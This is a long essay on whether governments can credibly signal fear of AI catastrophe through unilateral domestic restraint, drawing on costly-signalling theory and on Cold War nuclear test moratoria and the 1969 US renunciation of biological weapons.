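# Can a government prove that it fears AI catastrophe by limiting itself at home?

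## How a costly action can reveal a government's fear

Costly signalling is a way to make a private motive believable by doing something that people without the motive would not find worth copying. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s. In Michael Spence's well-known example, an employer cannot see which applicants are able, but able people find a degree easier to earn, so the employer can learn something from the degree even if the courses were useless. Political scientists later borrowed the idea to study threats, alliances and disarmament, where one government has to guess another's intentions.

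Some governments say they fear that advanced AI could escape human control, with catastrophic results. Some also practise self-binding, meaning that they limit themselves or their own companies without a treaty requiring it. Rivals tend to be suspicious of professed fear, because a country that leads in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) would keep its lead more easily if others were afraid, and a country that trails would like the leader to slow down. To a rival, a government that professes fear could be a fearful state, which believes that advanced AI could escape control and would accept losses to prevent it, or an ambitious state, which mainly wants to lead in AI and may profess fear to slow its rivals.

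Words alone cannot distinguish a fearful government from an ambitious one, because both can issue the same warnings of catastrophe. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2004) explains why in the case of threats of war, and the reasoning applies directly here. If a statement were enough to make an opponent concede, resolved and unresolved leaders would all make it, and the opponent would have no reason to believe it. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making it or by breaking it.

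Statements alone can sometimes be credible. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) points out that adversaries who bargain over several issues can often believe each other about which one matters most, because a government that lies about its priorities risks winning concessions on the wrong issue. But this works only when the liar stands to lose something, and an ambitious state gives up very little by exaggerating its fear of AI.

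### Tying hands and sinking costs

The standard account of how governments get out of this trap is *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1997). In its model, two states dispute a prize, and only the defender knows how much it cares about the prize. The defender chooses how large a signal to send, from zero upwards. The challenger sees the signal and decides whether to challenge. If it does, the defender either fights or gives way.

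The two kinds of costly signal differ in when the defender bears the cost. A defender can sink costs, which means bearing a cost at once that it can't recover whatever it does later. The usual example is mobilising troops. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to bear a cost later only if it breaks its word. Leaders mostly do this with public promises, which expose them to audience costs, the political penalty for publicly going back on a commitment. The idea of tying hands is older than Fearon's model. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces it to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in the 1950s was looking for ways to make American promises to defend distant allies believable. *International Institutions* (Martin, 2010) treats tied hands as commitment and sunk costs as signalling. Tied hands change what a government will later want to do, whereas a sunk cost doesn't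 affect later choices and only reveals what the government already wanted.

One of Fearon's two main results is that, in equilibrium, leaders never bluff with either signal: no leader spends money or makes a promise and then backs down when challenged. With sunk costs, a leader who doesn't care enough about the prize to fight for it won't care enough to spend money on signaling that he would. With tied hands, leaders who mean to fight lose nothing by promising to, so they make the biggest promise they can. A smaller promise therefore reveals doubt, and a bluffer has to either risk as much as they do or keep quiet.

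The other result is that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war. A leader who ties their hands suffers no penalty if they keep the promise, but if the challenger presses on anyway, they cannot retreat without ruin. Fearon also left open why the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in every real crisis.

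Real signals seldom fit only one type. Mobilising an army costs money whether or not it fights, but Slantchev argues that it also ties the leader's hands, because better odds of victory make fighting more attractive. Signals that are purely sunk costs may be very rare. Altman and Quek (2024), in *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, reviewed the examples that scholars of international relations usually give and found almost no clear-cut ones. Governments prefer to spend the money on something useful. This makes a professed fear of AI harder to judge, because the useful things a fearful government might buy are often things an ambitious government would also want.

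Noam Reich, a political scientist at Yale, poses a more radical challenge. In his theory of "dynamic screening", resolved states do not use sunk costs or audience costs to signal at all, and other countries take such signals as a sign of hesitation. If he is right, costly signals could fail to show sincerity even in the crises that Fearon's theory was meant to explain.

### Four kinds of cost, and an experiment

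Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two signals, sunk costs and tied hands, differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost is conditional. The sender incurs sunk costs immediately, whatever it does later, but incurs tied-hands costs later and only if it breaks its commitment. These two distinctions give four possible combinations, and the literature had discussed only two of them.

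Installment costs fall due later, whatever the sender does. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost, and the years of guarding and maintaining the weapons are installments. Unlike with a sunk cost, the sender may stop paying installments, so a rival has to judge whether the payments will continue.

A government pays reducible costs up front but recovers some of them if it does what it said it would do. Quek's example is bomb shelters, which save lives if the government goes to war but are wasted if it backs down. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy asked for more military spending, started a civil defence programme and planned fallout shelters. These measures were unlikely to change the outcome of a battle over Berlin, but they would have made a war less terrible for a government that was prepared to fight one. On Quek's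 account, this is why gestures that look inexpensive can still be somewhat convincing.

In December 2017 Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Every participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory. Each then read about one type of cost at one of three levels: 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. In the reducible version, for instance, X had paid 10 and would get 10 back if it carried out the threat. Participants rated how likely X was to do so, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were these:

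| Type of cost | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs made the threat more believable than a free one. The increase for high installment costs was small enough that chance could explain it. Low costs of these three types did not make the threat more believable, and average belief fell slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. Only reducible costs raised belief at both steps, from no cost to a low cost and from a low cost to a high one.

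The comparison between rows is less reliable than the comparison within them. All four threats in the zero column carried no cost, yet their averages range from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording of the scenario apparently shifted the averages by more than one point, whereas a high tied-hands cost shifted them by less than half a point. The participants were also ordinary Americans judging a threat of war between imaginary countries. Quek cites another study in which a highly elite sample responded to costly signals much as a national sample did, which helps a little. Still, the flat stretch between 0 and 2 suggests that most kinds of modest gesture persuade no better than talk, which should worry any government that hopes to show its fear of AI with one.

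A costly signal can also fail to influence its audience. Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016) reports three controlled experiments in which players could pay to back up a threat. Players whom Quek had randomly given high resolve paid more often, as the theory predicts, so paying was evidence of resolve. But the players on the other side made little use of that evidence and did not give way as the senders expected.

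### From threats to fears

Fearon's model and Quek's experiments concern threats, whereas a government that says it fears AI wants a rival to believe that it will hold back. Yoder compares coercive bargaining, which relies on threats, with this kind of reassurance, and finds reassurance systematically harder, though not impossible.

The main problem is that sending a convincing signal hurts honest governments too. A leader who means to fight loses nothing by promising to, and spending on arms improves the chance of winning. But a leader who means no harm, and disarms to prove it, becomes more exposed to the rival and to third parties. Many honest governments will therefore send only weak signals, which dishonest ones can easily copy. In AI this becomes the exploitation dilemma, in which restraint strong enough to convince a rival may also give that rival an advantage to exploit.

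Tying hands works less well for promises of restraint than for threats. Voters who dislike a foreign power have little reason to punish a leader for breaking such a promise to it, and Yoder cites experiments in which participants punished broken promises less than broken threats, or not at all. Concern about AI is also a long-run matter, and Fearon warned that over the long run leaders and circumstances change, so a promise binds a distant successor less than the leader who made it. In such cases, he wrote, sunk costs may be the only feasible signal.

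A country that is gaining power is also hard to trust, because it has reason to behave well until it is strong. In the early 2000s, American observers could not tell whether China cooperated with American-led institutions because it shared their aims or because it was still weak. A hostile China would also have cooperated, to avoid containment while it grew. Similarly, a government that expects to pull ahead in AI might accept limits this year and drop them when they begin to hurt.

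Other governments may also doubt the motive behind an action. In Yoder's example, China might want the South China Sea for its natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. The United States would worry about some of these motives far more than others, so China has an interest in pointing to the harmless ones. Domestic AI rules raise the same doubt. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage distinguishes a domestic arena, where governments support innovation and protect their citizens from its harms, from an international one, where they seek security without alarming other governments more than they intend. A rule on AI developers may serve only domestic aims. A foreign ministry reading a licensing statute will find it hard to tell whether the government fears losing control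 of AI systems or wants to protect consumers, police speech or shelter established firms.

In one respect, though, fear of AI is easier to show than ordinary goodwill. A state that believes its own AI projects could end in disaster expects to be safer if it restrains them, whereas a peaceful state that disarms gets no safety from the gesture itself. This expected safety makes up for part of what the state gives up, but mainly if its government really holds the fear.

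### When the signal separates

A separating signal is one that the fearful state sends and the ambitious state does not, so that observers can tell them apart. Yoder puts the test in terms of net cost: the more a signal costs a dishonest sender on balance, the more credible it is. Suppose a government is considering a unilateral moratorium, a halt that it announces without waiting for others to agree. Let C be what the halt costs in lost lead, S the value the government puts on the safety it buys, and B the value of having the rival believe in its fear. The net cost is C − S, and the government halts if B is greater. If B is the same for both kinds of state, the halt separates them when

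C − S (fearful) < B < C − S (ambitious).

An invented example shows how narrow or wide that window can be. A state that pauses AI development loses a lead worth 100. The fearful state values the resulting safety at 80, and the ambitious state values it at 5.

| | Fearful state | Ambitious state |
|---|---|---|
| Lead lost | 100 | 100 |
| Value of the safety gained | 80 | 5 |
| Net cost of pausing | 20 | 95 |
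| Result if the rival's belief is worth 50 | gains 30, so it pauses | loses 45, so it does not |
| Result if the rival's belief is worth 120 | gains 100, so it pauses | gains 25, so it pauses too |

If being believed is worth 50, only the fearful state pauses, so a rival who sees a pause can correctly conclude that the state is afraid. Now suppose being believed is worth 120, because a convinced rival would stop its own AI work altogether. The ambitious state then has reason to pause too, and the rival learns nothing from a pause. A rival who works this out will presumably not stop because of the pause alone, so the fearful state can't show its fear by pausing.

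A rival that wants to learn whether a government is really afraid should therefore not offer too much in return for a pause. If the rival responds with a partial slowdown worth 50 rather than a full stop worth 120, a government without that fear no longer gains by faking it. Yoder describes a related strategy for states facing a rising power. They keep up limited containment whatever the other side does, so that a hostile government gains less by pretending.

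The figures also depend on who is pausing. For a country with little frontier AI, the loss of lead might count as 10 instead of 100. The ambitious state's net loss then falls to 5, and because being believed is worth 50 to it, it pauses gladly. Calls for a halt from countries far behind are therefore weak evidence of fear, even when they are sincere.

A failure to pause also doesn't show that a government is unafraid. A pause at home adds less safety if the rival carries on and builds the dangerous system itself. If this cuts the fearful government's gain in safety from 80 to 30, its net loss from pausing rises to 70. That is more than the 50 it would gain from being believed, so it keeps building, just as a greedy government would.

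The same arithmetic applies to promises, with an added penalty for breaking them. An ambitious state can announce a pause, gain 50 from being believed, and then break its word. If it loses only 10 in audience costs, it comes out 40 ahead, plus whatever lead it preserved. The penalty must exceed 50 to deter a state that plans to break its promise. Unlike Fearon's resolved leader, an honest government still loses 20 by keeping its promise.

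Spending money is a harder way to prove fear than it looks. Suppose a government spends 40 on a safety institute that, apart from the impression it makes, is worth nothing to either a fearful government or an unafraid one. Both face a net cost of 40. If being believed is worth 50 to each, both will spend the money, and if it is worth 30, neither will. A bigger budget raises the cost equally for both, so a rival will learn nothing from even an enormous sum.

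The exception arises when being believed is worth more to one state than to the other. A fearful state might value the rival's slowdown at 70, because a disaster in the rival's laboratories would reach its own citizens, while an ambitious state that cares only about commercial advantage values it at 30. An outlay of 40 would then separate them. In general, the signal works when the fearful state's benefit exceeds its own net cost and the ambitious state's benefit falls short of its own. But the ambitious state can also be the one that gains more from being believed. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that among states on course for a decisive lead, an aggressive one has more to gain from lulling its rivals than a restrained one. The theory does not settle whether a real ambitious government would gain more or less than a fearful one from a rival's slowdown, which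 is a question of fact.

### Sorting AI measures by cost

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies Quek's four types to AI. It classes public commitments, such as unilateral policy statements, votes in international bodies and pledges to test models, as tying hands. Sunk costs include licensing and registration requirements for algorithms and large investments in testing facilities. Installment costs include ongoing verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres. Reducible costs include investment in more interpretable models (ones whose workings people can follow), promises to help develop AI investment standards, and alternative design principles for AI-enabled systems.

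The scheme is useful for working out when a government bears the cost, but some of the placements are debatable. A licensing rule seems only partly a sunk cost, since companies go on paying to comply for years and a later government can repeal it. The reducible group has a deeper problem. Building bomb shelters is persuasive because they are worth the money only to a government that goes to war, but an ambitious state that pays for interpretability research may recover the money through better products. The separating condition requires that an ambitious state would mind paying the cost, and we can't tell whether it would from the type of cost alone.

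CSET adds two complications for domestic measures. First, private companies lead much of AI development, and they may weigh costs differently from their home governments. A restriction that executives find painful may matter little to a ministry, or the reverse. Second, governments can send costly signals without meaning to. The report's example is American support for "democratic AI", which could cause a rift with partners who do not share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

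This suggests four questions about any step a government takes in the name of AI safety: what did the government give up, would an ambitious state have done the same, could rivals check it, and how did they interpret it?

An assessment of the cost has to cover who bore it and whether it could be stopped, and Quek advises breaking a mixed signal into its parts before judging it. It is harder to tell whether an ambitious government would have taken the same step, because nobody can observe the government that might have been in office instead. The best available evidence is usually the step's other benefits. If it also won votes or helped domestic industry, an ambitious government could well have taken it.

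A rival can learn from a government's sacrifice only if the rival can verify it. But opening a programme to inspection can expose weaknesses that a rival might exploit, so even a government that intends to comply may refuse inspection.

The theory mostly assumes that rivals will draw the right conclusion from a costly step. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) tested that assumption with two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people most likely to change their minds after a costly signal of reassurance were those who had needed reassuring least, so the signal pushed opinions further apart. Officials with intelligence reports may judge such signals better than the public does. But if they respond the same way, a government's restraint will do most to convince foreigners who already thought it sincere, and those who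 suspect a trick may go on suspecting one even when the government has made a real sacrifice.

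## Unilateral pauses in nuclear testing, 1958–1963 and 1985–1987

Three times during the Cold War, a superpower stopped some or all of its nuclear tests without a treaty requiring it to. These halts are probably the closest historical precedents for a unilateral pause in AI, because each one slowed a government's own work on a dangerous technology and left its rivals free to carry on. Historians can also study the reasoning behind them, because archives on both sides have released papers in which officials worked out what their country would lose by halting tests and argued over what the other side meant by a halt.

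### The parallel halt of 1958

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003), a collection of declassified American documents with commentary. Fallout alarmed people around the world, particularly after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a test series, announced that it would unilaterally stop testing. American officials looked for an ulterior motive. Philip Farley, a State Department adviser, suggested that week that Soviet leaders probably saw a test ban as "a relatively cheap way" of keeping other countries from building the bomb.

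American motives were no less self-interested. President Eisenhower had remarked in 1954 that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot". A halt in 1958 would also have preserved an American lead, since a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that by the end of that year the United States should be ahead in nearly all weight classes of nuclear weapon. In August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same, with treaty talks to open in Geneva on 31 October. All three countries held last-minute tests in September and October, and the Soviet tests ended that country's unilateral halt after about six months.

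That rush makes the halt weaker evidence. A laboratory that has just finished a test series loses little by stopping, because it has months of results to study. An AI company that announced a pause on the day it finished training a new model would be in a similar position.

The military sacrifice grew as the halt went on, and the two sides judged it differently. By 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that the moratorium was delaying weapons development and endangering national security, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department history. But a scientific panel that reported to President Kennedy that summer saw no urgent need to test and expected the United States to keep its technological lead for some time. The halt kept the Soviet Union behind. In September 1961 a Soviet diplomat told an American counterpart that his country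 had held 70 tests and the United States "over a hundred". Burr and Montford put the American figure closer to 200.

Neither government could be sure that the other had stopped testing. Experts meeting in Geneva in 1958 had designed a network of 170 control posts to detect tests, but nobody built it. American scientists then announced new data suggesting that underground explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, warned that the Soviets would see this as "a breach of faith", and they did treat it as a diversion. The Americans had in fact made an honest mistake, overestimating how many small earthquakes occur on Soviet territory, and secrecy delayed the correction for years. In April 1961 the head of the CIA told Kennedy that detecting a small Soviet test would be a "matter of luck". Washington would therefore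 have had trouble telling whether the Soviet Union was keeping to its pause or cheating.

For its last 20 months, the halt was not backed by a firm promise. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States "free" to resume testing from the new year, but said that it would hold off voluntarily. After that, foreign opinion seems to have been a large part of the reason the country did not resume. In August 1961 Kennedy told his advisers that the country should clearly resume fairly soon, and that the reaction at the United Nations was a serious problem.

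The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin and with one day's notice, so Kennedy did not have to resume first. The UN General Assembly urged the Soviet Union not to explode a 50-megaton bomb, but it did so on 30 October. The two superpowers held more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962. Audience costs from foreign opinion had delayed an American government that wanted to test, but they did not stop the Soviet government.

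### Kennedy's pledge of June 1963

The treaty talks had meanwhile stalled over inspections. The Americans wanted eight to ten visits a year to Soviet territory to check whether suspicious tremors were underground tests, but the Soviets would accept only two or three. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought the inspectors would be spies. He later wrote that they would have found his country "in a relatively weak position".

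On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, Kennedy called for an easing of the Cold War and announced that the United States would hold no more nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other countries held none. He also said that senior negotiators would soon meet in Moscow. He, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already arranged the meeting in secret letters.

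The United States gave up little by making the pledge. American forces had finished a long series of atmospheric tests the previous November, and underground testing continued. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had advised in 1962 that under an atmospheric ban the United States could keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. Kennedy told his National Security Council a month after the speech that such a ban was "to the advantage of the U.S." The Joint Chiefs disagreed, arguing that only tests "in all environments" could keep the American lead. To win them over, the government promised to stay ready to test in the atmosphere again. It kept ships, aircraft and laboratories on standby until 1993, at a total cost of $1.6 billion to $3 billion. By the separating condition, the pledge was a weak signal, because an American government with no interest in peace could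 have made it too.

The Soviet Union nonetheless responded quickly. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. Until late that spring he had flatly rejected a treaty that allowed underground tests, but on 2 July, in East Berlin, he proposed banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators settled the text in Moscow within days, and the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

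Khrushchev still distrusted the United States after Kennedy's gesture. In the same East Berlin speech, he accused the West of using inspections as a cover for intelligence work. The treaty did not require him to trust the Americans, because each side could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's borders, without inspectors.

Khrushchev also had a reason to sign that was unrelated to Kennedy's sincerity. China was close to testing its first bomb and had fallen out with Moscow, and the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as almost the only government refusing to cooperate. The Soviet foreign minister's wife said much the same at an embassy reception, where she explained that a ban would let Moscow "call [Beijing] to account" when it tested.

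### Osgood's scheme and the "Kennedy experiment"

Some American academics, who had argued for several years that a government could start disarmament on its own, saw the episode as more than a convenient bargain. A passage quoted at the start of *Unilateral Initiatives*, a scholarly article on the strategy, gives the basic reasoning. Nobody negotiated the arms race, which grew out of each side's separate responses to the other, so perhaps governments could wind it down in the same way.

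Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, turned this idea into a procedure in the early 1960s and called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. A government announces a small concession in advance, explains that it is part of a deliberate policy of easing tension, and invites the rival to respond in a way it chooses. The government carries out the concession on schedule whether or not the rival has agreed to anything. The concession should be easy to check, and it must leave the government able to retaliate if attacked. If the rival doesn't respond, the government makes further small concessions for a while. If the rival does respond, the next concession can be a little larger. If the rival tries to take advantage, the government resists on that point but keeps the general offer open.

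Under Osgood's approach, the rival is supposed to learn from a series of concessions, because a government that only wants to lull its opponent will tire of making them without a return. Unlike in costly signalling, no single concession has to be too burdensome for a dishonest government to copy. Small concessions reduce the exploitation dilemma, since none gives the rival much to seize, but each is weak evidence. Quek's American participants gave no extra credit to threats that carried a low cost, although each judged only one threat and saw no series of concessions.

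In *The Kennedy Experiment*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni (1970) treated the second half of 1963 as a test of these ideas. After Kennedy's speech, the Soviet Union stopped objecting to sending UN observers to Yemen, and the United States stopped objecting to restoring the full status of Hungary's UN delegation. Khrushchev announced a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed to set up a direct communications line, signed the test ban, and in the autumn supported a UN resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit. Kennedy also approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union. The sequence looks much as Osgood would have predicted, with small steps first and negotiated agreements later.

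The exchange slowed in the autumn. On Etzioni's account, the gestures had worked so well that they had become a political problem for the administration. It thought Western hopes for further agreements were growing too high. West Germany was objecting more and more bitterly, and an election year was coming.

The events of 1963 are a seriously flawed test of Osgood's method, though. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders only eight months before the speech, and the quarrel with China was already pushing Khrushchev towards an agreement. The leaders had also privately settled on the Moscow talks before Kennedy made his first public gesture. Any of these could have produced a treaty without the psychological effects Osgood described. Most of the concessions involved little sacrifice, so they could not show whether the method works when restraint is painful. The main agreement left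 both countries free to keep developing weapons, and Burr and Montford conclude that it furthered the arms race by making underground testing routine.

### Gorbachev's nineteen months

A pause that required a greater sacrifice began 22 years later. In January 1985 an American research centre proposed a moratorium to the Soviet leadership after the Reagan administration had turned it down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power that March, took up the idea. His halt covered all Soviet nuclear explosions, including underground ones, and began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. It was supposed to last five months but was extended four times, according to Fieldhouse and Norris's *Nuclear explosions*, a chapter of the 1987 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research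 Institute.

| Gorbachev's announcement | Halt to last until | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late July 1985 | 1 January 1986 | American tests continued |
| 15 January 1986 | 31 March 1986 | An American test on 22 March |
| 13 March 1986 | The first American test after 31 March | An American test on 10 April; Moscow declared itself free of its commitment the next day |
| 14 May 1986, after the Chernobyl accident | 6 August 1986 | American scientists began monitoring the main Soviet test site in July |
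| 18 August 1986 | 1 January 1987 | Moscow said in December that it would resume after the first American test of 1987 |

The United States tested in early February 1987, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February. According to the count the Soviet government published in December, the United States had conducted 24 tests since the halt began, four of them unannounced.

The Soviet Union's sacrifice is harder to estimate. It reported nine explosions in 1985, all before August. At that rate it would have held roughly two dozen more during the halt, about as many as the United States did. But it gave up less if its laboratories had held tests early to beat the deadline, as American officials suspected. A draft letter from Reagan to Gorbachev in the Reagan Library's *CHRON August 1985 (4)* (1985), a folder of declassified White House papers, complains of "an apparent acceleration" in Soviet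 testing just before the announcement. Time called the freeze "rather self-serving".

In the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), a secret paper of 8 December, seven senior Soviet officials, including the foreign minister, advised ending the halt. They warned that further abstention "might cause harm to our security" while the Americans went on testing. They were not writing for a foreign audience, so their warning is good evidence that the halt was a real sacrifice.

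The same paper also supports the American suspicion that the moratorium was propaganda. It described the moratorium as having been of great political importance and proposed a public statement that would "exert further pressure on the US". It also set out a plan to keep testing in 1987 at about its earlier level to avoid losing the goodwill, and discussed which day of the week would bring the best coverage in the Western press.

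Besides persuading Reagan, the halt could therefore win Gorbachev support among Western voters and legislators. A Soviet leader who did not fear nuclear war would have valued that support just as much. In terms of the separating condition, this raised the benefit of the signal for both types of sender and made it less informative. Gorbachev's fear may still have been genuine. In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok argues that the threat of nuclear disaster was an important reason the new Soviet leaders pursued disarmament, and he quotes the former foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in support.

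American officials thought the Soviet moratorium was also aimed at opinion abroad. The August 1986 extension "seemed designed primarily to play to" Western critics of Reagan, according to a government analysis of Soviet media held by the Reagan Library (1986). *Note From Jack Matlock of the National Security Council Staff*, written the same month, called the moratorium a centrepiece of the Soviet "propaganda offensive". Matlock guessed that Gorbachev had taken a risk with the original proposal and decided to stick with it when he saw it gaining ground in world opinion. He listed accepting American proposals on verification, reducing weapons and ending the war in Afghanistan as better evidence. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, added "Moratorium on unrealistic proposals" to the list by hand.

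The United States had other objections besides propaganda. Reagan said that the country lagged behind in modern weapons and had to catch up before it could stop testing. His staff doubted that they could verify a ban, and accused the Soviet Union of breaking earlier test treaties. That accusation rested partly on disputed estimates of the size of Soviet tests. A 1974 treaty, which both countries observed without ratifying, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. In January 1986 the CIA revised its estimating method, which Fieldhouse and Norris say may have reduced earlier estimates by about 20 per cent.

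### The seismometers near Semipalatinsk

Neither side could verify a halt on underground tests in 1958. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, began to do so in 1986. On 28 May it signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and three around the American site in Nevada. University scientists set up the first station in the Soviet Union on 9 July, as they reported in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*.

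Monitoring worked better close to the test site. High-frequency seismic waves are the best way to tell explosions from earthquakes, but instruments can record them accurately only within about 3,000 kilometres. In July 1985, shortly before the halt began, a new array in Norway had picked up a very small Soviet explosion that the standard networks failed to identify. The American group planned to do far better with seismometers near the site. According to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), seismometers in boreholes 300 feet deep would detect blasts there as small as a few tons. A Soviet government that meant to cheat would have been foolish to let the group install them.

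The stations provided only limited evidence, however. They started work 11 months into the halt, and the borehole instruments were not due until January 1987, so the scientists relied on simpler surface equipment for the rest of 1986. The stations also monitored only one site. On 1 August 1986, the ground shook near another Soviet test site, in the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, and regional data were not enough to determine whether the cause was a test. Smith reports in *Geosciences* that recordings from farther away later showed it was an earthquake.

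The Soviet hosts could also end the arrangement when they liked. Before resuming tests in February 1987, they ordered the Americans to switch off their instruments for at least three days, according to the wire story *Soviets to resume N-testing* in Papers Past. The order revealed that a test was coming, which suggests that a host can't easily hide the end of a halt by shutting out the monitors.

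The project persuaded only some people in Washington. Several moderate members of the House of Representatives thought that it might signal a real change in Soviet attitudes to verification. On 8 August 1986 the House voted 234 to 155 to stop all but the smallest American tests for a year, provided that the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection. The measure was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, publicly criticised the project. The administration would not let Soviet seismologists visit the planned Nevada stations unless they also attended an American test and a demonstration of its own measuring equipment. Kertzer and colleagues found a similar split in their surveys about Iran, where reassurance worked best on people who were already the least worried.

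### Why Khrushchev answered and Reagan did not

If sacrifice made restraint believable, and a rival who believed it responded, Gorbachev should have done better than Kennedy. Gorbachev stopped all nuclear tests for nearly 19 months, with foreign observers present for part of that time, while the United States kept testing. Kennedy had given up only atmospheric tests, and only for a few weeks, when Khrushchev made his offer, and no other country was testing in the atmosphere on a scale that threatened the United States.

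The main difference was in what Kennedy and Gorbachev asked the other side to do. Khrushchev could answer Kennedy by giving up tests that he did not badly need, under a treaty that did not require him to trust the Americans. To answer Gorbachev, Reagan would have had to stop testing altogether, and his government had already decided against that. A secret directive that Reagan signed in August 1982 called testing "indispensable to a credible nuclear deterrent" and ruled out even negotiating a complete ban for the time being. It also said that a ban might favour the Soviet Union even if the Soviets complied. An official who accepted that reasoning could believe everything Gorbachev said about nuclear war and still refuse to stop testing.

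Some American officials apparently did believe Gorbachev. The Reagan administration was split over whether his wider programme of January 1986, which called for abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000, was propaganda or a serious plan. The National Security Archive concludes from the documents that Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, took it seriously. The United States kept testing anyway. A government that pauses its AI programme out of fear could likewise see its rival carry on, if the rival accepts that the fear is real but thinks that it needs the technology more.

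China also made it easier for Khrushchev to answer Kennedy in 1963, because he could use a test ban against Beijing. Reagan had no comparable third country to embarrass by joining Gorbachev's moratorium. Kennedy's speech was as public as any of Gorbachev's, but private letters had prepared the way for it. Reagan's draft reply in August 1985 expressed "regret and some surprise" at how quickly Gorbachev had announced his moratorium.

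Some progress followed Gorbachev's halt. Later in 1987 the two governments agreed to negotiate on testing in stages, beginning with verification, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another moratorium, less than three months before the Soviet Union dissolved. This time an American halt followed, but by then the Soviet Union, whose weapons had justified American testing, was gone. Congress voted for the halt in 1992, and President George H. W. Bush signed it into law although he had opposed it.

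## The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons altogether, and the United States destroyed its stocks and converted its laboratories before any treaty required it to. It gave up more than a country that halts nuclear tests, which keeps its bombs and can start testing again. About two years later the Soviet leadership secretly approved a huge expansion of its own biological weapons programme, which became the largest any country has run.

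### What Nixon gave up

Soon after taking office, Nixon ordered a study of chemical and biological defence, the first in more than 15 years according to the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969). The National Security Council's six-month review involved every relevant agency and concluded that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. The country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germs were hard to control once released. Nixon said biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

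President Nixon announced the decision on 25 November, just after meeting congressional leaders. *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) presents it as one of several major disarmament initiatives. The secret order behind the speech, published by the Office of the Historian as *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renounced both lethal biological agents and those that only incapacitate. It also committed the United States to the aims of a British draft treaty banning biological warfare.

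Nixon's renunciation left a good deal in place. The United States would keep its chemical weapons for retaliation, and it excluded herbicides and riot-control agents from the renunciation. Biological research could continue for defensive purposes such as immunisation, and scientists could study offensive uses of germs where they needed to know what they were defending against. The CIA was to keep monitoring other countries' biological capabilities.

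The army destroyed its biological agents and munitions between 1970 and 1972 while American and foreign journalists watched, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Part of the main research centre, Fort Detrick in Maryland, went to the National Cancer Institute.

### A cheap sacrifice

If Nixon's advisers were right, the United States lost very little by renouncing biological weapons. It also stood to gain if other countries followed. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests that American planners feared poorer states would take up germ weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb" to offset the American nuclear arsenal. Persuading those states that the weapons were worthless would protect an American advantage. The review adds that heavy criticism at home and abroad over the use of herbicides in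 Vietnam gave Nixon another reason to make a gesture.

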